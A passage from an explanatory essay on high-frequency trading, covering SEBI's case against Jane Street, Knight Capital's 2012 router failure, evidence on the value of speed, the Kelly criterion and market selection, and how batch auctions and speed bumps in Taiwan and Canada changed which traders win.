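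SEBI also chose most of the 18 days it examined from Jane Street's most profitable ones. It stresses that profit does not prove wrongdoing, but selecting days this way could make the pattern look more reliable than it was. If the firm had traded the same way on days when the index kept rising, it would have lost money, and those days would probably not be in the sample.

SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and demanded ₹48.4 billion ($570 million, according to Fortune, 2025) in allegedly unlawful gains. The firm had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in just over two years. Jane Street deposited the ₹48.4 billion, and SEBI lifted the ban on 21 July 2025, according to The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*.

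Jane Street then appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for documents it says it needs for its defence. It points to two reviews from late 2024, by the National Stock Exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department, which reportedly found no evidence that its trades had moved the index to benefit its options. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, the reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months in SEBI's order.

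The firm repeated its denial before the tribunal in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* says the tribunal has since finished hearing arguments about the documents and reserved its decision. SEBI told the tribunal that its case was still at the investigative stage.

### Who does the adapting?

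If SEBI is right, the strategy depended on a good understanding of other traders, many of whom bought and sold options without trading the shares. Speed seems to have mattered little, since Jane Street took hours to build its positions. The origins of the case also suggest that much of the important knowledge was held by people, who could take it to another firm. SEBI started looking into Jane Street after press reports about a lawsuit in which the firm accused others of using its secret strategies for Indian options.

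People also did most of the adapting in the spoofing simulations. HBL traders updated their estimates after every order, but they could not switch to ignoring the order book when it became unreliable. The researchers calculated which traders would be better off ignoring it, and designed the more cautious versions of HBL. At a trading firm, a researcher who noticed that a strategy had started losing money would do this work. Dou and colleagues likewise describe traditional trading algorithms as fixed rules written by people.

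Reinforcement learning can move some of that work into the program. The simulated learners discovered spoofing and retaliation on their own, but they could make as many mistakes as they needed in markets whose rules stayed the same. On a real exchange, every failed experiment costs money, and opponents may change before the program has learned from it. It therefore makes more sense to let programs learn small decisions they make thousands of times a day, such as how to place an order, and to leave rarer changes in strategy to people. Dou and colleagues note that US regulators have already approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning.

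## Which trading firms survived, and what market selection rewards

A trading firm can disappear despite having excellent researchers, or grow very large with ordinary forecasts. What has happened since to the firms that led the industry in about 2009 gives some idea of what competition selected for among firms, as opposed to among their algorithms.

### What became of the leaders of 2009

Getco, which had assembled the fastest cable route between Chicago and New Jersey, was one of the largest high-frequency traders of 2009. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) collects the accounts of Getco and its rival Virtu from public filings. It also covers KCG, which Getco and Knight Capital formed when they merged in July 2013.

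| Year | Getco's trading revenue, $ million | Virtu's | KCG's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 955 | – | – |
| 2010 | 865 | – | – |
| 2011 | 897 | 449 | – |
| 2012 | 527 | 582 | – |
| 2013 | – | 624 | 904 |
| 2014 | – | 685 | 1,274 |
| 2015 | – | 758 | 1,180 |

Getco's revenue fell by 45% in three years, while its spending on communications and data processing rose from about $43 million (4.5% of revenue) to $91 million (17.2%). This is what we would expect of a firm losing its lead in an arms race. But Virtu was also a fast market maker, and its revenue rose by 30% in 2012, when Getco's dropped most sharply, so a general decline in high-frequency trading cannot explain both results.

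Other firms disappeared through takeovers. Citigroup sold Automated Trading Desk's order-handling business to Citadel Securities in 2016. In 2017, Virtu bought KCG for about $1.4 billion and DRW bought RGM Advisors. Hudson River Trading (HRT) bought Sun Trading in 2018. Because the buyers were rivals, some of the programs and staff probably outlasted the companies. The CFA Institute attributed the consolidation to lower profits and reported that some firms had resorted to sharing fast communications because of the cost.

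It is hard to say how lean those years were. Tabb Group's estimate of $1.1 billion for US market makers in 2016 probably covers only part of the business. Virtu and KCG alone had trading revenue of $1.9 billion in 2015, though some of it came from other countries and other assets. In Sweden, where Baron and colleagues could see every trade in 25 large shares, high-frequency traders' total revenue did not fall between 2010 and 2014. Their revenue per million kronor traded fell from about 103 kronor to 59, but they traded almost three times as much.

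### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight mainly handled other people's orders. AP reported that it took them from brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade. A program called a router then sent the orders to exchanges. The router had to track how much of each customer's order it had filled so that it would stop sending once the order was complete.

In 2005 Knight moved a section of the router's code to an earlier point in the sequence, and one of its functions stopped working, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error*. The defect did no obvious harm until 1 August 2012, when the New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for retail investors' orders and those orders triggered it. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more, according to the regulator's account reproduced in UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market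 access rule*. To fill 212 customer orders, it sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Getting rid of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, about 7% of their value. The loss brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors including Getco and TD Ameritrade put in $400 million to keep it open.

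Knight lost its independence because of bad testing and weak controls, not because of its forecasts or its speed relative to rivals, although a slower router would have done less damage before someone stopped it. The customer business survived. Two years after the failure, KCG's revenue was a third higher than Getco's had been in 2009, and about 30% of KCG's revenue came from sources other than trading with the firm's own money.

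### What it was worth to be the fastest

The Swedish data give the best measurement of how much speed was worth to a firm. Sweden's financial regulator gave Baron and colleagues records of every trade in 25 shares from January 2010 to December 2014, including the traders' names. Sixteen high-frequency firms, all international, traded enough to be included.

To measure a firm's speed, the researchers looked for cases in which another trader accepted one of its quotes and, within a second, the firm accepted someone else's quote for the same share on the same exchange. They took the delay that only one in a thousand of these reactions beat, which shows how fast the firm could react when it tried. Then they ranked the firms by speed each month and compared their daily revenue, allowing for how long they held shares, how much stock they carried and how often they accepted other traders' prices.

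| Speed rank | Daily revenue, kronor | Daily trading, million kronor | Annual Sharpe ratio (return divided by risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 50,984 | 680 | 12.1 |
| Second to fifth | 26,345 | 399 | 7.9 |
| Slower | 10,894 | 198 | 2.3 |

The fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as firms outside the top five. Absolute speed made no significant difference once rank was taken into account, even though the fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to 10 over the five years. This agrees with the race model of Budish and colleagues, in which only relative speed matters. Faster firms made more money because they reached more opportunities. They did not reliably earn more per krona traded, so there is no sign here that they were better at judging which trades to make.

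Fast firms might also have had better staff or more money, so Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered a quicker connection. Three firms moved up the speed ranking, and their average daily revenue rose from 9,537 kronor to 52,770. The average for the four firms that moved down barely changed, from 31,557 kronor to 32,811. The comparison covers only seven firms, and the two groups started with very different revenues. Baron and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The journal version, *Risk and return in high-frequency trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2019), reports the same main conclusions.

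Speed and the month together account for only about 17% of the variation in firms' monthly revenue. Slow firms also stayed in business. The industry's average reaction time remained around 25 milliseconds throughout, which by the end was thousands of times longer than the leader's. The fastest firm's revenue in these shares was also small, at about $6,500 a day, or $1.6 million a year, at the exchange rate of late 2014. A large company would have to win in many markets to support itself.

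At least a quarter of the firms lost money on average, before costs. Some may have made it back on futures and options, which the data exclude. Luck can't explain much of the ranking, because a firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month tended to be 0.63 standard deviations above average the next. Firms new to trading a stock were slower than established firms, earned less and were more likely to quit.

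### The leaders of 2025 and 2026

The top firms in 2025 were much larger. These figures come from *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by VCCircle that relied on documents and unnamed sources.

| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Jane Street | 39.6 |
| Hudson River Trading | 12.3 |
| Citadel Securities | 12.2 |
| JPMorgan, for comparison | 35.8 |

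Jane Street's total includes gains on its stakes in private companies, among them the AI developer Anthropic, but the report does not give the size of those gains. Jane Street also has a business that works like a hedge fund and holds positions for weeks or months.

The three trading firms together took in about $64 billion, some 13 times the estimated $5 billion a year from latency arbitrage in shares worldwide. The figures are not directly comparable because Aquilina and colleagues projected their estimate from 2015 London data and counted only shares, while the firms' total includes revenue from every kind of trading in an unusually volatile year.

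Suppose, generously, that including futures, bonds, currencies and options raised the total value of the races to $15 billion, and that these three firms won every race. That would be less than a quarter of their revenue. Without Jane Street, whose figure is the most doubtful, $15 billion would be about 60% of what the other two earned. But two firms cannot win every race, so most of their revenue very probably came from something else. Speed also helps a market maker get to the front of the queue and correct its quotes, so we can't assume the rest was a reward for prediction.

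Jane Street's total includes gains and losses on investments as well as short-term trading. In July 2026 the firm lost about $15 billion, its first losing month in around a decade, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month*. Part of the loss came from its stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet on AI companies, and part from Asian shares. The firm's usual hedges did not protect it because those shares fell gradually, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*. Yet Turner Batty, a Jane Street partner, told staff that the firm's short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever".

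Even after the loss, Jane Street had made more than $40 billion by the end of July. It had reported $16.1 billion for the first quarter. If all these figures are right and use the same measure, it made around $39 billion in the second quarter alone, more than in all of 2025 up to the last few days of December. Market making alone is unlikely to have more than doubled in three months, so its investments probably gained a great deal of value in the spring and lost some of it in July.

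Market conditions helped the others too. Davies (2026), in *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*, reports that HRT's revenue was up 74% in the first nine months of 2026 and Citadel Securities' was up 29%. He credits "the right kind of volatility". When prices bounce up and down without going far, a market maker keeps buying on the dips and selling on the rises. Many quantitative funds did badly in the same market.

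### Explanations other than speed

The London firm XTX Markets comes closest to testing prediction against speed. In Bloomberg's *Tiny Bank-Beating Trading Firm Doesn’t Use Any Human Traders* (2016), its co-head Zar Amrolia said it would be exciting to see whether machine learning could beat a faster but less sophisticated algorithm. XTX had spent its money on computing and data instead of microwave links. According to XTX Markets (2026), it has since ranked first in five out of six years among electronic firms that trade UK and EU shares directly with clients, with a volume of €177 billion in 2025.

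That is a success for a firm built on forecasts, but it only partly answers Amrolia's question. The ranking measures volume, not profit, and a client who trades directly with XTX has already chosen its price, so XTX doesn't have to race other firms to an exchange.

Capital let some firms make trades that others could not. A market maker that must close its position within seconds can't buy what a pension fund wants to sell over an hour. XTX told Bloomberg in 2016 that it could hold positions for ten minutes or more, using £100 million of regulatory capital. Jane Street takes no outside money, so no investor can withdraw funds in a bad month, though it does have lenders. Capital is also partly a result of earlier success. A London recruiter quoted in eFinancialCareers' *Are pure high-frequency trading firms quietly dying?* said the big fast firms had made so much money that they were spending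 the excess on slower strategies. The recruiter was anonymous, but Jane Street's and HRT's longer holding periods fit the claim.

Retail investors' orders can be worth more to a market maker than a better model. Suppose a market maker earns one cent a share by quoting on either side of the fair price. On an exchange, the price then moves against it by 0.9 cents on average, because some of the people trading with it are better informed. With orders from retail investors, who rarely know anything the market does not, the price moves against it by only 0.3 cents. The firm therefore makes 0.1 cents a share on the exchange and 0.7 cents on retail orders, with the same forecasts and machines. It could pay brokers 0.2 cents a share for the retail orders, give the customers a price 0.2 cents better than the exchange's, and still make 0.3 cents, three times its profit on the exchange. Knight, Citadel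 Securities and Virtu all built large businesses on such orders.

Regulation removed some competition. After the 2008 crisis, the US Volcker rule stopped banks from doing most trading for their own profit, and stricter capital rules made it expensive for them to hold inventories of securities. Kevin McPartland of the research firm Greenwich Associates said in 2016 that trading firms were stepping in where banks' trading had become less profitable. The firms could gain this business without being better at it than the banks. But JPMorgan's revenue shows that the banks had hardly left. The rules also gave every trading firm the same opportunity, so they don't explain why Jane Street earned three times as much as HRT.

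Luck is easier to rule out as an explanation for trading profits than for investment gains. Virtu reported one losing day in 1,238 in its share prospectus, which is very unlikely to be luck alone. A stake in Anthropic is closer to a single bet, so one good result is poor evidence of skill.

The largest firms combine speed, models, capital and willingness to take risks, so it is impossible to say what percentage of their success comes from each. The Swedish figures and the size of the race estimate suggest that speed decides who wins particular trades, but that becoming one of the largest firms takes other advantages.

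### Do markets weed out mistaken traders?

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition selects accurate beliefs. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian compared competition to natural selection. Profitable firms survive and others copy them, even if they don't understand why they are profitable, so an observer will see sensible behaviour even if nobody planned it. Alchian noted that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the greatest possible profits, and that it may make them by luck.

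Milton Friedman applied a similar argument to speculation in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates* (1953). Speculators who push prices away from their proper level must on average buy when prices are high and sell when they are low, so they lose money to people who do the opposite until they have too little left to affect prices.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when this is true, most fully in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). Take two traders who bet every day on an event that happens 55% of the time. Anne believes the right figure, and Ben believes 60%. Each divides all his or her money between the two outcomes in proportion to those beliefs. When the event happens, Ben's wealth grows relative to Anne's by a factor of 60/55. When it does not, it shrinks by 40/45. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is:

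0.55 · ln(60/55) + 0.45 · ln(40/45) = −0.0051

After 1,000 days, this small difference will typically leave Ben with about 0.6% as much money as Anne. Blume and Easley prove that traders with accurate beliefs win in this way, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk, provided that traders can bet on every possible outcome, total wealth in the economy stays within limits, and all traders save at the same rate.

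The last condition matters a lot. If Anne spends an extra 1% of her wealth each day, she loses about 0.010 a day relative to Ben, almost twice what his mistake costs him. After 1,000 days, Ben is more than 100 times richer than Anne. In the same way, a trading firm that pays out its profits can fall behind a less accurate firm that keeps them.

Blume and Easley also show that, among traders who learn by Bayes' rule and whose models all include the truth as a possibility, the market favours those with fewer quantities to estimate. A trader with a larger model makes more mistakes while learning and never wins back the money. But if the smaller model leaves out the truth, its owner keeps losing forever. The proof therefore supports using the simplest model that is still correct, but traders who don't know which model that is can make little use of it.

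Blume and Easley show that these conclusions can fail when traders cannot bet on every outcome, as is the case in real markets. Market size also limits selection, because a good strategy may run out of profitable trades. The Medallion fund could not reinvest all its profits, so it never took over the market despite its better forecasts.

### How bet size can decide who survives

Anne and Ben both bet sensibly given what they believed. Traders who choose the wrong amount can fail even if their forecasts are excellent. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the relevant formula in 1956. Suppose a trader stakes a fraction f of his or her money on each of a series of even bets and wins with probability p. The average growth rate per bet is:

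g = p · ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f)

It is highest when f = 2p − 1. Someone who is right 55% of the time should stake 10%. The table shows the typical (median) result of starting with $1 million and making 1,000 bets.

| How often the trader is right | Stake on each bet | Typical final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4% | $2.2 million |
| 55% | 2% | $6.0 million |
| 55% | 10% | $150 million |
| 55% | 20% | $0.87 million |
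| 60% | 40% | $0.09 million |

The trader with the best forecasts loses 91% of their money, and the one with the worst forecasts more than doubles theirs. Recovering from a 40% loss takes a 67% gain, so a trader who stakes 40% on each bet must be right about 60.3% of the time to break even.

Over a short period, the ranking can look very different. Suppose two groups of traders are right 60% of the time. The careful ones stake 20% of their money on each bet, which is the Kelly amount, and the reckless ones stake 40%. After 20 bets, the typical careful trader is up by 50% and the typical reckless one is down by 5%. But about one in eight traders in each group will have won at least 15 bets. With exactly 15 wins, a reckless trader has multiplied the original money by 12, and a careful one by only 5. Most of the richest traders at that point will be people who bet too much. If investors then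 give them more money, selection rewards a habit that will probably ruin them later.

Mistaken beliefs can even help a trader survive. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in papers from 1990 and 1991 how traders with wrong beliefs could earn more than those with right ones. Overconfident traders hold more of the risky assets, which pay more on average. Their mood swings also make prices less predictable, which discourages better-informed traders from betting against them.

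Kelly's formula shows why this works. Suppose every trader cautiously stakes a quarter of the amount it gives. An accurate trader who knows that the chance of winning is 52% stakes 1% of their money, while an optimist who thinks it is 54% stakes 2%. The optimist is wrong but ends up closer to the best stake of 4%. After 1,000 bets, the optimist typically has 82% more money than at the start, compared with 42% more for the accurate trader.

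This example assumes that the odds stay the same however much the optimists bet, and the 1991 model of long-run survival by De Long and his co-authors makes a similar assumption. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006), by Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield, lets traders affect prices. In its model, traders who follow Kelly's rule with correct beliefs drive out those with wrong ones. If traders are more cautious than Kelly's rule implies, moderate optimists can survive and accurate traders can lose out. Extreme optimists still fail, and so do pessimists. The paper also finds that mistaken traders can keep affecting prices after they have lost nearly all their wealth, for instance because they still care a lot about rare events that others neglect.

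Jane Street's large positions made it more money than any rival in 2025 and cost it $15 billion in one month of 2026. Neither its revenue nor one bad month is enough to tell whether the firm was taking about the right amount of risk or had been lucky with too much. Batty told staff in a note that the firm had become more selective about risk and had closed a significant part of the positions that lost money.

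### Does a long memory help?

Traders who save more of their profits are clearly more likely to survive in these models. Learning from a longer history seems likely to help too, because luck has more influence on a short record. The economist Blake LeBaron tested this with simulations in papers published in 2001 and 2002, including *Evolution and Time Horizons in an Agent-Based Stock Market*.

His simulated investors divided their money between a share and a safe asset. They chose among trading rules by checking how each would have performed in the past, and they differed in how far back they looked, from months to decades. The process that generated dividends never changed, so old data were just as relevant as new data. When every investor had a long memory, prices settled near the level economic theory predicts.

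When LeBaron mixed investors with long and short memories, prices swung much more than dividends did, trading was heavier, and the short-memory investors stayed in business. Investors who all look at the last few months tend to pick the same rules at the same time, and their trading creates temporary patterns. These patterns make recent prices informative, but an investor who gives equal weight to thirty years of data will miss the patterns. The short-memory investors had helped create the conditions that suited them, so the long-memory investors could not easily drive them out.

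LeBaron's simulations concern how far back traders look, not how long they hold positions, and he chose both the rules and how his investors learned. But they do show that selection need not lead to patience, even where patience would make the market calmer and more accurate. A trading firm can avoid part of the dilemma by learning from a long history while still responding to last week's market. HRT trains its networks on two decades of data, and Jane Street retrains its own as new data arrive.

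## How changes in market rules change who wins

Exchanges set the rules that decide which traders come first. If fast traders won mainly because exchanges process orders in the sequence they arrive, different traders should win when an exchange reduces the advantage of being first. A few exchanges have tried this, giving researchers something close to an experiment.

### Three ways to slow a race

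Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short time and then matches them all at once at a single price. A speed bump is a deliberate delay between an order reaching the exchange and taking effect. It is symmetric if it applies to every message and asymmetric if it exempts some. An exchange can also randomise the sequence in which it handles messages, for instance by delaying each one by a random amount of time.

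Suppose public news makes a market maker's quote outdated. A sniper's order reaches the exchange 20 microseconds after the news, and the market maker's cancellation arrives 10 microseconds later.

| Rule | Sniper's order takes effect | Cancellation takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading | 20 microseconds after the news | 30 microseconds after the news | Sniper trades |
| Auction every 100 milliseconds | At the next auction | Before the next auction | Quote almost always gone |
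| Delay of 350 microseconds for everyone | 370 microseconds | 380 microseconds | Sniper trades |
| Delay of 350 microseconds for the sniper only | 370 microseconds | 30 microseconds | Quote gone |
| Random delays of 1–3 milliseconds (one possible draw) | 2,420 microseconds | 1,330 microseconds | Quote gone this time |

With auctions, the sniper succeeds only if an auction falls in the 10 microseconds between the two messages, a chance of 1 in 10,000. In the model by Budish and colleagues, if the time between auctions is τ, a speed advantage of δ is worth only δ/τ as much as in continuous trading.

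Auctions also reduce what a market maker loses when it fails to cancel an outdated offer. Say it is still offering one share at $100.00 after news that makes the share worth $100.10. In continuous trading, the first sniper to respond buys it for $100.00, and the market maker loses 10 cents. In an auction, snipers have to outbid each other, so the price rises to about $100.10 and the market maker loses almost nothing. A sniper who overestimates the value will win the share and lose money, so accuracy matters more than arrival time. Traders can still race to act on news that arrives just before an auction closes, or to trade first on any other exchange that trades the same share continuously.

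A delay for everyone doesn't help the market maker in the table, because the cancellation waits as long as the sniper's order. A delay helps only if the exchange exempts some actions from it. IEX, which US regulators approved as an exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, but it doesn't delay its own price updates to certain hidden orders that follow the best prices on all US exchanges. A sniper's order sent in response to a market move arrives after the update, so the owner of the hidden order doesn't need to be fast.

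An asymmetric delay protects any market maker who can cancel before it ends, so its length determines how fast a market maker has to be. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) reports that the exchange operator Cboe sought approval in August 2018 for a random delay of 3 to 4 milliseconds on orders that accept existing quotes. News from Chicago takes 4 milliseconds to arrive by microwave, so the delay would have held a sniper's order back until at least 7 milliseconds after the news. By then, a market maker with a good fibre link could have cancelled. Market makers would still race each other for the front of the queue at the new price.

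Randomisation leaves a trader with a small lead almost no advantage. If every delay between 1 and 3 milliseconds is equally likely, a trader who is 10 microseconds ahead beats a single rival 50.5% of the time. A lead of a full millisecond still wins 87.5% of the time, so traders still have a reason to compete over milliseconds.

With random delays, snipers would still outnumber the market maker, so the market maker would lose most races. The delays would save the racers money on technology, but in the race model they would not make trading cheaper for investors. Snipers could also improve their chances by sending several copies of each order, unless the exchange limited the copies or charged for them.

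### Fewer snipers in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments give the clearest view of which strategies spread under each rule. Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, set up 24 markets with six people in each. At any moment, a participant could act as a market maker or a sniper, or stay out. Programs carried out these decisions, so the participants' reflexes did not matter. For a fee, participants could cut their program's delay from 0.5 seconds to 0.1. Half the markets traded continuously, and the other half held an auction every three seconds.

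| Conditions | Rule | Market makers | Snipers | Bought speed | Narrowest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Continuous | 54.0% | 31.0% | 56.1% | 0.23 |
| Calm | Auctions | 78.1% | 20.8% | 19.7% | 0.10 |
| Volatile, few investors | Continuous | 30.2% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 0.68 |
| Volatile, few investors | Auctions | 78.8% | 14.5% | 31.7% | 0.18 |
| Volatile, many investors | Continuous | 40.1% | 49.5% | 69.2% | 0.71 |
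| Volatile, many investors | Auctions | 72.9% | 14.0% | 20.7% | 0.15 |

In volatile markets, about half the participants sniped under continuous trading, but only about one in seven did under auctions. The model by Budish and colleagues predicts a larger change, from five in six traders sniping to none, and from everyone buying speed to nobody.

One reason for the difference may be that three-second auctions did not make speed worthless. Fast traders had a lead of 0.4 seconds, which let them exploit slower market makers if the asset's value changed during a particular 13% of each interval. In the calm markets, the value changed every four seconds on average. After allowing for the spread, a lone fast sniper would have gained about 0.35 units per change, so the expected gain per second was:

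0.13 × 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.011

Speed cost 0.010 units a second, so it was still only just worth buying. It was worth more in the volatile markets, where the value changed every second.

With auctions, participants' average profit fell in the two volatile conditions, from 0.60 to 0.37 units and from 4.31 to 1.52, while investors paid much narrower spreads. In calm markets, average profit rose from 0.09 to 0.44. Real trading firms could therefore have good reason to oppose auctions, even though auctions save them money on technology.

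The experiment measured people's choices among only a few strategies. Everyone saw the asset's true value, so nobody could profit from a better forecast. The experiment is good evidence that auctions discourage sniping, but it could not test whether forecasters would replace snipers.

### Taiwan gives up its auctions

On 23 March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange made the opposite change, from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. If the auctions had protected market makers from snipers, market makers should have lost more to better-timed orders after the switch.

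In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) studied the shares of 100 large Taiwanese companies. They compared the period from November 2019 to January 2020 with the period from May to July 2020, leaving out the start of the pandemic. They also matched each share with a similar one in South Korea, where the trading rules had not changed.

The spread that investors paid has two parts. Price impact is how far the price moved against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade. The rest, called the realised spread, covers the market maker's other costs and any profit. The table gives both in basis points of the value traded.

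| | Auctions | Continuous trading | Change relative to Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Realised spread | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Total | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5.1% |

Market makers lost more to price moves, as the race model predicts. These losses rose 39% in the most heavily traded third of shares, where public signals change most often, and 33% in the least traded third. Trading volume rose 5.8%, which also fits an increase in sniping. Prices did not become consistently more accurate.

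Investors' total costs rose by much less than market makers' losses, and did not rise at all in the least traded shares. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending races in London would save investors about 17% of the spread. Their formula assumes nothing else changes, but in Taiwan the realised spread fell. Market makers may have saved money because they could sell unwanted shares at any moment instead of waiting for the next auction.

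Taiwan also taxes each sale of shares at 0.3%, or 0.15% for market makers. The tax probably makes many snipes unprofitable, so the same change might have a larger effect in a country without one.

It is not known which firms or strategies gained. Indriawan and colleagues had records of trades and quotes without the traders' identities, so they inferred sniping from its likely effects and could not check whether fast firms took business from better forecasters. Checking this would require records that identify the traders, like those from Sweden, for the months before and after a rule change.

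### Fast market makers gain in Canada

The relaunch of the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha on 21 September 2015 comes closer to showing who won. Alpha began delaying most messages by a random 1 to 3 milliseconds. It exempted market makers' orders, and cancellations of those orders, if the orders were above a minimum size and could only add to the book, not trade immediately.

The exemption gave market makers a way to avoid large investors as well as snipers. A fund that wants more shares than any one exchange is offering usually has its broker send orders to several exchanges at the same time. After the relaunch, the order to Alpha was still waiting when the other orders traded. A fast market maker could see those trades and cancel its quote on Alpha before the fund's order took effect.

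Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, measured how often this happened. They looked at trades that used up all the shares on offer at the best price across Canada's exchanges. Before the relaunch, traders obtained 85% of the shares Alpha had displayed at that price, compared with 34% afterwards. Market makers' losses to price moves fell from 2.94 to 2.13 cents a share on Alpha and rose from 3.48 to 3.74 cents elsewhere.

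Fast market makers earned over a cent a share more on Alpha than on CX2, an exchange with nearly the same fees but no delay, while slower ones did worse on Alpha. A market maker had to react in less than a millisecond to benefit from the exemption. Speed was therefore still rewarded, but the delay moved some of the reward to firms that were fast at cancelling.

Studies disagree about the effect on investors. Chen and colleagues found that trading became more expensive across Canada. Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, found no material change in costs. They worked for the Bank of Canada and an industry regulator, and their data identified trading desks, which made it easier to recognise retail investors' orders. They also found that the average trade on Alpha grew from 150 to 260 shares.

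Both results are compatible with a gain for fast market makers. Alpha handled less than a tenth of Canadian trading at the end of 2015, so a few firms could have earned more there without changing the national average much. Anderson and colleagues compared investors who used Alpha often with those who used it rarely, and did not compare fast market makers with slow ones.

They did find that frequent users of Alpha adapted by sending larger orders and splitting fewer of them between exchanges. A trader who understood how market makers would respond to the new rule could do this without being faster or forecasting better.

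In July 2023 Alpha replaced the random delay with a fixed one of 1 millisecond. A broker can now send an order to Alpha, wait a millisecond and then send its orders to other exchanges, so that they all take effect together. According to TSX (2023), which runs Alpha, institutions then obtained 87% of the shares they tried to trade there, up from 75%. Retail investors' success rate rose from 86% to 91%, and prices moved against market makers more often after a trade. These are the exchange's own figures, but they suggest that the delay's randomness had been important in protecting market makers.

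### IEX and the currency markets

IEX provides less evidence about which strategies succeed. Chen and colleagues put its share of US trading at 2% in 2017, with about 80% of that in hidden orders. This shows that the exchange attracted some traders who wanted its protection, but not whether they earned more or what kind of forecasts they used. IEX's share was too small to have much effect on which strategies succeeded across the market.

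Currency dealers often have a protection similar to an asymmetric speed bump. Under a controversial practice called last look, a dealer gets a brief chance to reject a trade at its quoted price if the market has moved. Some currency platforms also randomise when orders are processed. EBS has shuffled messages that arrive within a few milliseconds of each other, and ParFX has given each order a random pause. There seems to be no public comparison of firms' profits before and after these changes, so the changes are weak evidence about who wins.

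### Why exchanges keep the race going

An exchange that ends the race for speed may lose income. Budish, Lee and Shim (2021) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges compete away most of their profit from trading fees but can still earn money by selling speed, charging for space beside the matching engine and for the fastest data feeds.

In the earlier race example, ten firms each spent $100 an hour on speed. Suppose $30 of each firm's spending went to the exchange. If the exchange ended the race by introducing auctions, it could lose $300 an hour, while investors would get the savings on the spread. The exchange would have to attract enough extra trading to replace that income, but its rivals could copy the auctions if they proved popular.

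Indriawan and colleagues point to trading fees instead. Snipers generate trades, and exchanges that charge per trade earn more when volume rises, as it did in Taiwan. The two explanations differ on how much exchanges earn from fees, but either source of income gives an exchange a reason to keep continuous trading.

An exchange that changes its rules risks losing business. Alpha's market share dropped from just under 15% to around 4% in the week after the relaunch, then recovered to 8–9% by December. Alpha changed its fees on the same day, so the delay may not have caused the whole drop. It also charged market makers a higher fee for orders exempt from the delay, which shows that an exchange can earn money from a speed bump by selling exemptions.

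Exchanges can also limit the risk by adding auctions without ending continuous trading. In 2021 Cboe got permission to hold auctions on BYX, one of its smaller US share exchanges, and planned to run them alongside continuous trading. Investors could choose the auctions, but anyone quoting in the continuous book would still face snipers.

### Lobbying for a favourable race

Trading firms tend to support rules that suit their strengths. XTX Markets, which competes mainly through forecasting, has lobbied for speed bumps, which angered some competitors, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Billionaire Math Geek Who Turned AI Into a Money-Printing Machine*. Its founder, Alex Gerko, calls the speed race wasteful. A delay that gave XTX time to correct its quotes would also protect it from faster firms, so his argument matches his commercial interest.

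Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers in continuous markets, has argued for keeping trading continuous. Its *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) uses Taiwan's switch from auctions to continuous trading as evidence. The TRADE reports that the firm found narrower spreads, more stable prices and higher volume after the switch. Indriawan and colleagues also found higher volume, but they found wider spreads and more volatility relative to Korea. Their comparison deserves more weight because it allows for the pandemic's effects on both markets and comes from academics with less to gain from the answer. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also published Citadel Securities' argument, in *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?*.

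Rival exchanges lobby too. Before Alpha's relaunch, Jos Schmitt, the head of a new competitor, Aequitas NEO, told Markets Media that the plan was "smoke and mirrors". He said it would help predatory high-frequency traders because they used the exempt type of order. Schmitt had a commercial interest in criticizing Alpha, and his own exchange later used a speed bump too. But Chen and colleagues found that fast firms did gain from the exemption, which supports part of his prediction.

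Continuous trading remains the norm on large exchanges in 2026, and individual venues decide whether to use speed bumps. Eurex's packet limit, which was due to take effect in April 2026, restricts one way of gaining a few nanoseconds, but orders still compete on arrival time.

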